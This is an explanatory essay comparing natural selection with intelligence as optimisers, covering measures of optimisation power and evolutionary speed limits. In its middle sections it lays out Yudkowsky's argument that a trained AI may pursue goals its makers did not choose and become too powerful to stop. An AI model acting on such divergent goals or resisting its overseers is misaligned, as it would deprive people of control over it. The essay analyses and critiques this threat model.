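# Is intelligence a more powerful optimiser than evolution, and what does that imply for the goals of artificial minds?

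## What is being claimed about evolution and intelligence?

Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits that help organisms reproduce become more common in a population over generations. Intelligence here means the ability to work out which actions will lead to a wanted outcome, and to take them. The two work very differently, but both produce things that chance would almost never produce, such as the vertebrate eye and the car engine. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked which is better at producing such things, and what the answer implies for artificial minds.

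The best-known answer comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed it in blog essays in 2007 and 2008. Very roughly, he argues that human intelligence designs things faster and more flexibly than natural selection does. Selection nevertheless produced human minds, and those minds want food, sex, friends and music, with no particular interest in leaving as many descendants as possible. He concludes that people who build an artificial mind should not assume it will want whatever they trained it for.

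### Natural selection and fitness

Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace discovered natural selection independently, and Darwin set it out in full in *On the Origin of Species* (1859). The biologist Richard Lewontin later reduced it to three conditions: organisms in a population vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* repeats one of Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they leave more cubs, and the cubs have long legs too.

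A small reproductive advantage is enough to make a trait common. Suppose, for simplicity, that cubs copy one parent's legs exactly, that one wolf in ten has long legs, and that long-legged wolves leave 10% more cubs than the others. In the next generation, the long-legged share is 0.11 / (0.11 + 0.90), or 10.9%. After fifty generations it is about 93%, without anyone choosing which wolves breed.

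Philosophers have found problem cases for Lewontin's conditions. Some populations meet all three and still do not change, because several variants settle into a lasting balance. Others change even though every variant leaves the same average number of offspring, because one variant breeds twice as fast. These cases do not undermine the argument about minds, which depends only on the kind of selection in the wolf example, the kind that builds complicated organs.

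*Fitness* is the expected contribution of a type of organism to later generations, relative to its rivals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* reports wide agreement among philosophers that fitness is a tendency, much as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. A long-legged cub killed by a falling rock was still fit, because its death was bad luck. If fitness meant the number of offspring an animal actually left, "the fittest leave the most offspring" would be true by definition and would explain nothing.

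The phrase "later generations" matters too, because descendants multiply. The same entry compares a type that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Their averages are equal, but the steady type is ahead by four to three after two generations and by 1,024 to 243 after ten. (The entry prints 512 for the steady type, which is the count after nine.) Philosophers are still arguing over a formula that covers every case of this kind.

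*Inclusive fitness* also counts an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction, weighted by how closely related they are. Yudkowsky's *An Alien God* (2007) gives the example of a gene that makes its bearer give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. The brother has an even chance of carrying the same gene. If a unit is worth the same number of offspring to each of them, the gene loses one unit and gains one and a half on average, so it can spread even though each bearer who makes the sacrifice is worse off. The weighting depends on the chance that a relative shares the variants that differ within the breeding population, which is one half for a sister. Overall DNA similarity doesn't affect it, so, as Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains, it makes no difference that chimpanzees share some 95% of a person's genes.

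### Optimising without intending

An *optimisation process* is any process that reliably brings about outcomes which rank high on some ordering and which would be improbable without it. The idea is easiest to see with a manufactured object. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, takes a Toyota Corolla, made of something like 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Of all the ways to arrange those atoms, only a vanishing fraction would be a car of any kind, let alone one as good as the Corolla. The smaller the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, the more powerful the process behind it. (The usual unit is the bit, one halving of the possibilities.)

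A rabbit is at least as improbable as a Corolla. Evolution can produce one because mutations arise by chance but selection is not random in which ones it keeps, so improvements accumulate. Shaking a box of atoms accumulates nothing, which is why it would never produce a rabbit, as creationists like to point out.

This works without anyone having the ordering in mind. *An Alien God* borrows a joke from the biologist George Williams about people who suppose that rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of passers-by. Genes for rattles became common because snakes with better rattles left more offspring, probably by surviving more often. Evolution is also not a single process across nature, since fox genes that help to catch rabbits spread among foxes while rabbit genes that help to evade foxes spread among rabbits. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth wears out. Selection has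 no means of giving them a painless death, because an elephant past breeding leaves the same number of offspring either way. The LessWrong wiki entry *Adaptation Executors* calls evolution a "historical-statistical macrofact about which ancestors did in fact reproduce", which is about right.

Describing selection as an optimiser is an approximation that can break down. Yudkowsky notes that one gene variant may displace a second, which displaces a third, which then displaces the original. During such a cycle, selection isn't moving up any preference ordering. A commenter on his essay objected more broadly that, with enough freedom in choosing the preferences, any behaviour can count as optimising something. Yudkowsky replied that the description is justified only where it allows predictions in advance. Selection does fairly well by that test, since a biologist who knows that genes spread by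 leaving copies can rule out the idea that a rattlesnake's rattle exists for the benefit of hikers.

### Criterion and goal

The whole argument depends on distinguishing a process's *selection criterion* from the other traits that selection brings along. A selection criterion is what a process in fact rewards or keeps, whether or not anyone intends it. *Selective processes bring tag-alongs* (Salamon and Rayhawk, 2009) gives the example of drawing ten objects from a bucket and keeping the one with the most polka dots. The criterion is the number of dots, but if dotted objects in that bucket tend to be red, the winner will probably be red too, although redness played no part in the choice. Which other traits come along depends on both the criterion and the contents of the bucket.

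A *goal*, by contrast, is an outcome that a mind represents and steers towards. A designer's goal does not become a goal of the thing designed. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a Phillips screwdriver, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because the goal of driving screws was in the designer's mind, not in the screwdriver. Other people can use the same screwdriver as a weapon or a chisel.

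Unlike screwdrivers, some animals have goals of their own. In *Willpower, Human and Machine*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains that evolution gave him hunger, and he worked out for himself that he should open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. Fitness was the criterion that shaped his hunger, but his goal is to eat the cheese. An "adaptation-executer" is an organism that runs mechanisms that worked for its ancestors, and it can do so without ever representing fitness. Some critics go further and say that evolution has no goals, so organisms cannot fail to meet them. The distinction between criterion and goal is compatible with that view.

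### Yudkowsky's two claims

The *power claim* is that selection and intelligence both hit small targets in large spaces of possibility, and that human minds now do so faster and more generally than selection does. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky compares the hundreds of generations a single helpful mutation needs to spread with the afternoon a programmer needs to design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts.

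Brains were adapting faster than natural selection long before humans existed. Squirrels learn where this year's nut trees are, which genes could not record because individual trees do not last long enough. Yudkowsky's *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007) argues that these quick brains are also narrow. No squirrel can learn to build a glider, but the flying squirrel's ancestors slowly acquired one through selection. For most of the history of life, then, brains were faster than selection but less general. Humans are both fast and general, and they can also preserve what they learn in writing, whereas what a cat learns is lost when it dies.

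The claim that intelligence is a more powerful optimiser than evolution is narrower than it sounds. Yudkowsky conceded in 2007 that no one could build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly. He calls evolution "stupid" relative to the time and material it consumes. His judgement is about speed, use of resources and generality, so selection could still have produced better things than engineers have in some fields.

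The *divergence claim* concerns what minds want. Within each species, selection has one criterion, inclusive fitness, but *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that no human being had an explicit concept of it before the twentieth century. People can enjoy sex whether or not it will lead to children, and they invented condoms. Yudkowsky describes the creature one might naively have expected instead, which eats only because it has reasoned that food is necessary for reproduction, and gives up sweets once they start to do harm. Its grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once their own survival became a net drain on resources. He grants that such a creature is possible in principle, but selection did not make humans that way.

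### The argument in steps

Put together and tidied up, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection and intelligent planning are both optimisation processes.
2. Human minds optimise faster than selection, with fewer resources, and over a wider range of problems.
3. Selection produced human minds, and its criterion was inclusive fitness.
4. Human minds have other goals, and people go on pursuing them when doing so lowers their inclusive fitness.
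5. So a process can shape a capable mind by one criterion and leave it with different goals.
6. Training an artificial mind resembles selection in the respects that made this happen.
7. So the makers of an artificial mind should not assume that its goals will match the criterion they trained it on.
8. Artificial minds may come to optimise more powerfully than people do, as people came to outdo selection.
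9. So artificial minds may pursue goals that their makers did not choose, and the makers may be unable to stop them.

Humans are one case, or at most one branch of a family of related cases, so they support a weaker conclusion about training than it may seem. One case is enough to refute the idea that a mind always adopts the criterion that shaped it, but it is little evidence of how often minds fail to do so, or by how much. It is therefore easier to defend leaving open whether an artificial mind's goals will match its training criterion than to defend assuming they won't. Biology also cannot establish that training resembles selection, which requires looking at how training works and what it produces.

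The power claim and the divergence claim are also logically independent. A squirrel wants nuts and has no notion of fitness, so its goals diverge from what selection favours, yet it is a far weaker designer than selection. Yudkowsky's imaginary creature that cares only about reproduction could out-engineer selection in every field and still want exactly what selection favours. Yudkowsky makes the general point in *Optimization* that sufficiently powerful optimisation processes need not all share one preference ordering.

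The claims about power and divergence support different parts of a conclusion about AI. A machine's power determines how much its goals would matter, whatever they were. A machine that can barely steer events will neither help nor harm humanity much, and a powerful machine with the goals its makers wanted would be very good news. Divergence is a reason to doubt that a machine will have those goals, but a machine with the wrong goals and little power would only be a disappointing product that its makers switch off. Muehlhauser and Helm, writing on machine ethics, combine the two claims when they write that the result could be disastrous if an AI's goals differed from people's and it became so much more powerful than them that they could not stop it from achieving those goals.

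Logical independence does not rule out a connection in practice. Only a fairly capable mind can invent a condom, so a gap between an animal's goals and the criterion evolution selects by may become large in an engineer even if it cannot be seen in a squirrel.

### Who disagrees, and where

Yudkowsky and those who side with him accept all nine steps. Other writers accept the biology but object to saying that people have failed evolution's goal, because evolution has no goals. Another criticism is that human desires still track reproduction, or things closely tied to it such as status, better than the condom example implies. Some critics reject the analogy, arguing that the usual way of training AI, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, is too unlike natural selection for the lesson to apply to AI.

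Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed how suddenly machines would gain power and doubted that a single one would race ahead of everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects his exchanges with Yudkowsky on the matter. The philosopher Maarten Boudry draws a different lesson from biology in *The Selfish Machine* (2025), which presents a peer-reviewed article of the same name that he wrote with Simon Friederich. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, so we should ask whether a superhuman computer evolved by natural selection.

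## How can the power of an optimisation process be measured?

Comparing evolution with an engineer requires a scale that applies to both. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed measuring a process only by how improbable its results are, regardless of how it works. This requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a *default distribution*, which is the probability of each outcome if the process were not at work.

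1. Rank the possible outcomes, and find the one the process achieved.
2. Add up the default probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as that one. If every outcome is equally likely by default, the total is simply the share of outcomes that are at least as good.
3. Take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that total.

As a formula:

power(x) = log<sub>2</sub>(1 / P(x))

Here x is the outcome achieved, P(x) is the default probability of doing at least as well as x, and the result is in bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Twenty bits correspond to a probability of about one in a million, and some outcomes are far less likely than that. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

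### A worked example

A hypothetical machine has 1,024 settings, ranked from best to worst without ties, and each is equally likely if nobody adjusts the machine. A technician adjusts it to the eighth-best setting. Eight of the 1,024 settings, or 1 in 128, are at least that good. The base-two logarithm of 128 is 7, so the technician has exerted 7 bits of optimisation power.

Now suppose the machine, left alone, ends up in one of the best eight settings a quarter of the time. The reciprocal of 1/4 is 4, so the same adjustment to the same setting counts as only 2 bits.

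The ordering matters just as much. For a saboteur who ranks the settings in reverse, 1,017 of the 1,024 are at least as good as the one the technician chose. If all settings are again equally likely, the result measures about 0.01 bits.

The score also depends on the size of the space. Adding another 1,024 useless settings, each as likely as the rest, would raise the technician's score from 7 bits to 8. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to make the measure precise, pointed out that adding a vast number of outcomes in which the laws of physics break would make anything that leaves physics intact look like a superb optimiser. Giving those outcomes the probability they would have by default, which is practically zero, stops them from affecting the score.

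A lot therefore depends on the default distribution, and it isn't always clear what that should be. In the same discussion, one of the review's authors described a robot that tidies a room. If the chance of finding the room tidy without the robot is 1 in 2,048, a tidy room counts as 11 bits of optimisation. Critics objected that this probability seems to be in the observer's head, whereas optimisation is supposed to happen in the world. The author replied that one could run a controlled experiment on the same messy room, once with the robot and once without it.

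The measured power of an optimisation process depends on the default it is compared with, and a default for evolution is hard to choose. An eagle's eye scores an astronomical number of bits against a random arrangement of atoms, but almost none against the eyes of the eagle's parents. A default for engineers is no easier to choose. A commenter on *Optimization* said that he might manage to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard, but probably nothing better than a litter on a desert island. Yudkowsky replied that building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, which is partly why he speaks of optimisation *processes*. Selection works on whole populations over long histories, so it is fairer to compare it with the engineering tradition than with one engineer on an island.

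Bits also don't measure difficulty. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) uses a commenter's example to show this. One task is to write ten million binary digits with no two neighbours different. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The other is to write ten million digits that play as a nice song when treated as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but writing the song is harder. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy only to someone who sees the shortcut. Someone who could only submit random strings and be told whether each was right would find the first task harder. Difficulty depends on who is searching and how, and human designers and natural selection search differently.

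### Orderings chosen afterwards

Toss a coin thirty times and write down the result. If somebody now declares that exact sequence to be the best of all possible outcomes, the coin has scored 30 bits, since only one sequence in about a billion is as good. The researcher Alex Altair, in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), treats the ordering as something the user supplies, and he concedes in a comment that the user can cheat. One can take whatever path a system followed, call that path the ordering, and conclude that the system is a strong optimiser. (He adds that another of his drafts solves the problem.)

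Yudkowsky makes his demand for predictions exact by asking whether the ordering shortens the description of what happens. Suppose you want to send a friend a record of the thirty tosses. Explaining that the coin "wanted" this exact sequence takes about 30 bits, because you have to spell out the sequence, and it saves only the 30 bits needed to send the results themselves. The message is no shorter, so there is no reason to say that the coin wanted anything.

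If all thirty tosses came up heads, "it wants heads" would be a much shorter message than the full list, but "it always comes up heads" is just as short and doesn't mention wanting. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that leaves out goals. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, passes this test. A weak player facing it can confidently predict the result but not its next move. Describing a system in terms of goals is useful when the outcome is easier to predict than the steps.

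Natural selection also passes the test, as the rattlesnake example showed. But whether it is useful to call something an optimiser depends partly on how much the observer can calculate. Yudkowsky accepts that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as we predict machinery, without mentioning what they want.

A high score is also weaker evidence of an optimiser than it looks, because the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the result is with an optimiser compared with how likely it is without one. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* supposed we knew that any optimiser in the area would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do as well only once in 1,024 attempts.

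An optimiser's score in bits depends on how outcomes are ranked, so bits alone cannot settle whether evolution or engineers are more powerful. If outcomes are ranked by success at reproducing, a butterfly gets a huge score and a car gets exactly zero, since every arrangement of atoms reproduces at least as well as a car. If they are ranked by usefulness for carrying four people to work, the scores are reversed. A fair comparison needs a task that both have attempted, such as flight, and a default that suits both. Even then, nobody could calculate the exact scores, which Yudkowsky says is true of nearly all real problems. He offers the measure as an ideal for rougher methods to approximate.

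### Dividing by resources

The formula gives full marks to a process that wastes everything it touches. As a commenter on *Optimization* pointed out, if cost does not count, the best method is usually to check every possibility in turn. Yudkowsky's remedy was to divide:

intelligence = optimisation power / resources used

Following Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also want to count the resources an optimiser spends. They start from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, which they call the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. Engineers have far more optimization power relative to the resources they spend than evolution does, which is what Yudkowsky means by calling evolution "stupid".

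Robin Hanson objected that dividing optimisation power by resources makes little sense, and suggested that Yudkowsky borrow the economist's production function, which describes how a system's output on a task depends on all its inputs. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky conceded that division was "very naive". For example, one mind might get 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but the second mind may be much better designed.

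If each operation tests one random candidate, a 40-bit target takes about 2<sup>40</sup> tries on average, or roughly a trillion, so the first mind may be doing no better than blind guessing. An 80-bit target would take about 10<sup>24</sup> random tries, but the second mind hit it with two trillion operations.

The ratio also needs a single measure of resources to divide by. Selection uses organisms and generations, while engineering uses salaries, steel and electricity. Market prices could convert some of these into a common unit, but Yudkowsky did not want a measure of intelligence that depends on whether market prices are sensible.

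He fell back on a partial ordering, in which one process ranks above another if it does better with the same resources. Many pairs cannot be compared this way, but he thought natural selection and human engineers could be. He wrote that human engineers would produce things "overwhelmingly superior to biology" if they had 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments. This may well be true, but nobody can test it.

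### Counting how much better

An ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't show how much better one is than another. A *utility function* adds this information by giving each outcome a number. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews several attempts to use such numbers.

Its starting point needs only bits. When an action has uncertain results, one can average the bits over the possible outcomes:

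power(a) = Σ p<sub>a</sub>(x) · power(x)

Here p<sub>a</sub>(x) is the probability of outcome x after action a. A design with an equal chance of a 7-bit or a 1-bit result scores 4 bits.

Utilities are harder to include in a measure of optimisation power because their zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Adding 3 to every utility, or multiplying them all by 5, does not change the preferences they describe, so it should not change the measure.

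One proposal therefore measures all utilities upwards from the worst outcome. It asks what fraction of the default expected utility, counted from that floor, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Write v(y) for the utility of outcome y minus the utility of the worst outcome, and p(y) for its default probability. Then:

power<sub>u</sub>(x) = log<sub>2</sub>(A / B)

A is the sum of p(y) · v(y) over all outcomes, and B is the same sum over only those at least as good as x.

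This survives adding 3 and multiplying by 5, but it has an odd weakness. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 1 and 10. Reaching the best one scores log<sub>2</sub>(11/10), or 0.14 bits. Now add a catastrophe with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of happening. The score for the same achievement rises to 1.58 bits. The review's authors give up the proposal because of this sensitivity to the worst outcome on the list. (They write that an impossible catastrophe can make the score arbitrarily low. On the definition as they put it in words, the score goes up instead, towards the ordinary measure in bits.)

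The researcher John Wentworth took another route. He converts utilities into a probability distribution q, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility. For any action a:

Σ p<sub>a</sub>(x) · log<sub>2</sub>(1 / q(x)) = c − expected utility of a

The left-hand side is the average length, in bits, of a message that reports the outcome in a code designed for q, and c is a constant. Maximising expected utility is therefore the same as minimising this average length. But as the review points out, the bits are now just units of utility. Doubling all the utilities doubles the gap in bits between two actions without changing the preferences.

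None of this lets us rank evolution against an engineer unless the two share a utility function. Altair doubts that utilities belong in the measure at all. He thinks an agent needs them to choose between gambles, such as a safe design and a risky one that might turn out better. Natural selection makes no such choices. Mutations happen, and some of the organisms that carry them die. If he is right, utility-based measures suit the engineer but not natural selection, and we have to use orderings to compare the two.

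### Robustness to disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint (2020) calls a system an *optimising system* if it tends to move into a small set of target states, T, from anywhere in a larger set, B, that contains T. B is called the "basin of attraction". The system must still tend to reach T after a disturbance pushes it to another state in B.

Under Flint's definition, a ball in a valley counts as an optimising system, since it rolls to the bottom from wherever you drop it. It counts more strongly if a robot is there to lift it over any barriers. Moving billiard balls don't count, because a nudge to one of them changes where they all come to rest. The definition also excludes a bottle cap, which is a problem case for some other definitions, because although the cap keeps water in the bottle, a molecule that gets out doesn't tend to go back in.

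Flint's examples include both evolved and engineered things, and the evolved ones recover well from damage. A team of builders, who are themselves evolved organisms, will replace walls that a vandal removes overnight. A tree cut through at the trunk can grow a new trunk. Flint wrote in 2020 that no human-made system could recover from dismemberment to that extent.

Flint also warns against crediting selection with the tree's growth. Selection produced the tree, but it doesn't drive the growth of its branches this year. The tree is a product of evolution, so the process itself has to be assessed separately. Flint does not attempt this, but his criteria suggest that evolution is stronger in one respect and a human engineer in another. A population can lose almost any one of its members and go on adapting, while a project can collapse when its only engineer falls ill. The engineer is better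 on what Flint calls *retargetability*, which is how small a change can give a system a new target. A one-line message can move an engineer from bridges to boats, whereas redirecting selection usually means changing which organisms survive and breed over many generations.

Flint offers no overall score. One could use log<sub>2</sub>(size of B / size of T), but that would again require a way to measure the size of a set of possible states.

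### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski (2019) argues that the word "optimisation" covers two activities that people often confuse. In *selection*, a process generates many candidates, tests them, and keeps the good ones. In *control*, a process acts only once and has to adjust as it goes. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which cannot try several routes and then choose the one that hit the target.

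Bits suit selection well because the candidates and the test are given, so one can compare the winner with a candidate drawn at random. With a missile, one has to imagine what it would have done without its guidance system. It might have flown straight on, tumbled or stayed on the ground, and each gives a different number of bits.

Evolution is an unusual case of selection. A computer search can go through a million rounds of worthless candidates as long as the last one is good. The candidates in natural selection are living organisms, and a species goes extinct if all its members fail to breed for one generation. Demski considered defining selection as optimisation in which only the final result counts, but he gives evolution as a counterexample.

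An engineer building a bridge uses both control and selection. Building it is control, because the engineer gets only one attempt. The engineer has probably compared many designs on paper first, which is selection. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay that builds on Demski's, emphasises that much of selection can happen in the mind, as when someone compares plans before building a house. Chess programs also do both, since they play each game once but search through a great many possible moves before making each one.

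So one can grade an engineer on how well they pick the best plan according to their own model of the world, or on the quality of the bridge they build. An engineer who searches very well for a plan but uses a bad model will still build a bad bridge.

Demski's distinction is a reason to distrust a single table that scores both evolution and the engineer in bits, though it doesn't show which is stronger. Evolution's score can come from counting variants that actually lived, while the engineer's score depends on guesses about what would have existed without the engineer.

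### Four senses of "more powerful"

These measures give different results partly because they capture different things. I split "more powerful" into four senses: reach, speed, resource use and generality.

| Sense | Question | For natural selection | For engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | How good an outcome does the process attain, on a stated ordering? | The best eye or wing it has produced | The best camera or aircraft they have built |
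| Speed | How soon does it get there? | Years, or generations | Months or years of work |
| Cost | What does it use up on the way? | Organisms that lived and died, and the energy they consumed | Labour, materials, energy and prototypes |
| Generality | Over how many kinds of problem does it work? | Problems whose solutions affect reproduction | Problems that people can understand well enough to work on |

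Yudkowsky's bits measure reach, and dividing them by the resources used takes efficiency into account. Legg and Hutter's definition mostly measures generality. Robustness has no row of its own, but it fits best under generality, because a process that copes with disturbances has in effect solved more versions of its problem.

An optimisation process's speed and the number of trials it needs are separate measures, though they are easy to confuse because slow processes often need many trials. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, for example, describes systems in which a slow outer process that needs many trials, such as reproduction, shapes a fast inner one that needs few. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* distinguished the total number of trials from the number that have to happen one after another. Testing a million bacteria side by side involves a million trials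 but takes no longer than testing one. For selection, the number of bits gained per generation therefore measures speed, but not how many organisms each generation used up.

An optimiser can also have great reach but little generality, or the reverse. By 2008 there was a program that provably never loses at checkers from the standard opening position. Nothing can have greater reach within that game, but the program can do nothing else. Exhaustive search works on any problem with a finite list of candidates and a test for them, and it always finds the best one if it can finish, but on most interesting problems that would take longer than the universe will last.

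We can call one process more powerful than another without qualification only if it is at least as good in all four senses and better in at least one. Otherwise, which process is more powerful depends on which sense someone cares about.

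## How fast can natural selection improve a design?

Natural selection works through differences in reproduction, and parents can have only so many offspring, which limits how much a population can change in one generation. Biologists have been trying to calculate that limit since at least 1961, and their estimates for a genome like ours have differed by a factor of about ten thousand.

The simplest calculation takes one line. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, imagines two parents who have 16 children. If the population is neither growing nor shrinking, two of the 16 survive to breed on average, or one in eight. Narrowing eight possibilities down to one takes three halvings, so selection can contribute at most 3 bits. For N offspring per pair:

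maximum bits per generation = log<sub>2</sub>(N / 2)

Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the number of children adds only one bit, and a pair would need about 8.6 billion children to reach 32 bits. Luck lowers the number of bits further, since some fit animals die in accidents and some unfit ones survive. Yudkowsky put mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation.

He treated this as a single budget shared by all the genes in the breeding population. Suppose one mutation gives its bearers 50% more offspring and another gives them 1% more. An animal with only the first will usually outbreed an animal with only the second, so the spread of the large improvement gets in the way of the small one.

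### The 25-megabyte calculation

Selection also has to preserve what it has already built. Mammals miscopy about one DNA base (one chemical letter) in 100 million per generation, and most errors that have any effect are harmful. A severe one kills its first bearer, while a mild one that kills one bearer in 10,000 will spread to about 10,000 animals before killing one. Each harmful mutation therefore leads on average to one death, or one failure to breed, a rule biologists call "one mutation, one death". The *mutation load* is the fitness a population loses to harmful mutations still in circulation.

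Yudkowsky combined this rule with the budget of 1 bit. If half the offspring die in each generation and each death removes one mutation, selection can keep up with roughly one new harmful mutation per animal. At one error per 100 million bases, an animal can therefore have about 100 million bases that matter. Each base is one of four letters, which is 2 bits, so the total is:

100,000,000 bases × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 25 megabytes

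The human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 750 megabytes. On this argument, about 97% of it must be junk.

Yudkowsky argued that natural selection probably reached its limit on total complexity within 100 million generations of the first multicellular organisms, and that it has since only replaced old complexity with new. He was defending his view that human intelligence outdoes evolution against the objection that selection, after running for 3.85 billion years, must have accumulated more power than ours.

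He had also written a short program to check the argument. Simulated animals mated at random, each pair had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. With an error rate of one in ten per site, he expected the population to maintain at most about 10 correct sites, but it maintained about 20.

The computer engineer Wei Dai rewrote the program to run faster and tried it with 1,000 organisms with 1,000 sites each, at a dozen different error rates. The number of sites that selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the error rate, so halving the error rate quadrupled the number. Yudkowsky's argument implied that it would only double. At an error rate of one in 200, Dai's population kept about 947 correct sites, compared with the maximum of 200 implied by Yudkowsky's argument.

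Yudkowsky withdrew the figure of 25 megabytes in a warning at the top of the essay. He said the calculation was his own and asked readers to cite only the biologist George Williams's older arguments and the Human Genome Project's finding that people have fewer than 25,000 protein-coding genes.

### One death can remove many mutations

According to a summary of the discussion on the LessWrong wiki, the mistake is in the step from deaths to mutations. Animals with a larger number of harmful mutations are more likely to die, so each death tends to remove more than its share of them. In Dai's example, two parents each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Sex shuffles the genes, so two of their four children might have 110 good genes and 90 bad ones, and the other two 90 good and 110 bad. If the second pair die, the survivors each have ten fewer bad genes than their parents did.

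The shuffling makes animals differ by roughly the square root of the number of mutations they carry. Removing the worse half of the population therefore lowers the average by about that much. Suppose G sites matter and the error rate is m. Each generation adds about G × m errors per animal, and selection can remove something like √G of them, so the two balance when:

G × m ≈ √G, or G ≈ 1 / m<sup>2</sup>

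At the human error rate this is 10<sup>16</sup> bases, more than three million times the size of the human genome. Under these assumptions, copying errors do not prevent the whole genome from being meaningful.

The result depends on whether the organisms reproduce sexually. A reader who switched Yudkowsky's program to asexual reproduction found that selection maintained 6 sites at an error rate of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. Halving the error rate roughly doubled the number of sites, so Yudkowsky had been right about the proportions for asexual organisms.

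In *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, Watkins (2008) derived both patterns mathematically. He imagines a geneticist in prison who can send messages to a colleague only by breeding fruit flies and releasing them. The longest message she can send measures how much information selection can put into a genome. If her flies were asexual and she culled half of them in each generation, she could keep perfect copies of a genome only up to about 0.69/m sites, where m is the error rate per site, because in a longer genome fewer than half of the young would be free of errors. At the human error rate, the limit is 69 million sites, which is not far from Yudkowsky's 100 million.

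For flies that reproduce sexually, the limit grows as 1/m<sup>2</sup>, where m is the error rate, but only if the population is larger than about 1/(4m). At the human error rate, that threshold is 25 million breeding animals. Geneticists estimate that early humans had far fewer, so a limit of 10<sup>16</sup> is much too high for us.

Some evidence also comes from real DNA. In 2007, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument could be tested, because it implied that no organism would have more than 25 megabytes of functional DNA. *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) states that small changes tend to reduce fitness in at least 7% of the human genome. That is about 49 megabytes, nearly twice Yudkowsky's limit.

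### Kimura, Worden and MacKay

The idea of a limit near one bit is much older than Yudkowsky's essay. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, the geneticist Motoo Kimura (1961) defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance, which is essentially how Yudkowsky later defined optimisation power. The physicist David MacKay read Kimura as setting a maximum of 1 bit per generation, if a generation is the time a population takes to double.

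Robert Worden published a similar limit in 1995 and argued that it also holds for sexual species. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) restates it. Worden measures the information in bodies and behaviour, because DNA can change without any visible effect. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and its descendants all have blue, the species has gained one bit. Over the long run, the total cannot grow faster than log<sub>2</sub>(N/2) bits per generation, which is typically a few bits. Each part of the body gets only a share of that, usually a small fraction of a bit.

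For example, suppose an organ for sensing electric fields would let a fish have 20% more offspring, and takes 40 bits to specify. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at random is about one in a trillion, so the organ has to evolve in stages. Worden supposes ten stages of 4 bits, each worth 2% more offspring. One fish in 16 has the first stage by chance, and that stage spreads to half the population in about 130 generations. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which is about 0.03 bits per generation.

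MacKay reached a very different answer in a 1999 paper and again in a 2003 textbook. In his model, each site in the genome is good or bad, and an organism's fitness is the number of good sites. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies.

In a population whose genomes have 100 million sites set at random, the average organism has 50 million good sites, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If the fitter half survives, the survivors average about 4,000 more good sites than the whole population did. When they mate, recombination restores the standard deviation to about 5,000, so selection can repeat the gain in the next generation. For a genome of G sites, the gain is on the order of √G per generation. If new variation comes only from mutation, MacKay's populations gain about 1 bit per generation.

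For this genome √G is 10,000, which gives the factor of ten thousand. Selection would take 100 million generations to specify the genome at 1 bit per generation, but roughly 10,000 at MacKay's rate. At 20 years per generation, that is two billion years compared with about 200,000.

Part of the gap comes from what each of them counts. Dai explained this with a puzzle about a student, Alice, who has to answer 100 true-or-false questions on a subject she knows nothing about. A friend who has stolen the answers can send her only one bit. If he sends the answer to one question, her expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If he instead tells her whether most of the answers are "true" or "false", she can give that answer every time. Her expected score is then about 54 (Dai's rougher formula gives 55), so the one bit gains her about four correct answers.

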